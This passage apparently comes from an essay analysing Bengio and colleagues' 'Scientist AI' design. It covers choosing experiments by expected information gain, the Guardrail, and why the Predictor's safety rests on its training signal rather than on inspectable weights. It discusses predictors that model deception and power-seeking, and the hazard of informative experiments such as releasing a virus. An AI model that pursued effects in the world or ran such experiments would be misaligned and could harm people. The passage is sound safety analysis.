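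Another objection is that good researchers choose experiments, look for missing data and follow up surprises, so a system that only answers questions might do worse than one that does these things itself. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scaffold or human researchers can make these choices. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment would come out positive with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second. For another experiment, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. A short program can get these probabilities from the Predictor, calculate expected information gains of 0.37 and 0.02 nats, and recommend the first experiment, so the Predictor doesn't need a drive to seek information.

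However, the program now chooses actions by something close to active inference's information term, which takes no account of safety. Releasing a virus, for example, might be a very informative experiment. So the program needs the Guardrail too, and it again faces the problem of search. Its choices also determine which data the next Predictor will learn from, but the safety argument assumes that nobody selected the data to bring about a particular effect.

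Bengio and colleagues propose that a learned component may choose what to look up with a tool only if "success" means a better approximation to the posterior, not some effect in the world. This works for searching a database but is harder to apply to a laboratory, where tools are meant to make something happen. They leave the design of such agents to later work, and warn that training the Predictor itself on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure they set out to remove.

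### What separates the Predictor from an agent

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by how they are used. A tool displays its plan, while an agent carries it out. The Scientist AI cannot rely on this distinction, because the same Predictor can both answer a scientist's question and guide a robot.

Whether the Predictor is an agent does not depend on the form of its computation either, so finding a search procedure inside it would not show that it is one. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to model people who plan, deceive and pursue power, and to forecast the effects of its own answers. To predict a grandmaster's next move, a network may have to identify good moves. The Explainer also searches for useful intermediate statements, much as a planner searches for useful actions.

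The design relies on the training signal. The Predictor may represent any goal and any plan, as long as its training never rewarded it for the effects of its answers. If training with such rewards and training without them happened to produce identical weights, the two networks would behave identically and be equally dangerous. The training signal matters because it changes which weights are likely to result, so the guarantee is a probability over training runs rather than a property someone could check in a finished network.

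The paper reports no experiments on how large this effect is. It suggests taking an existing language model, training it further on labelled claims and facts with the new objective, and checking whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. This would take fewer resources than building the whole system. Because such a model would have begun by imitating people, a good result would be evidence for the new training but could not show what a Predictor without that history would be like.
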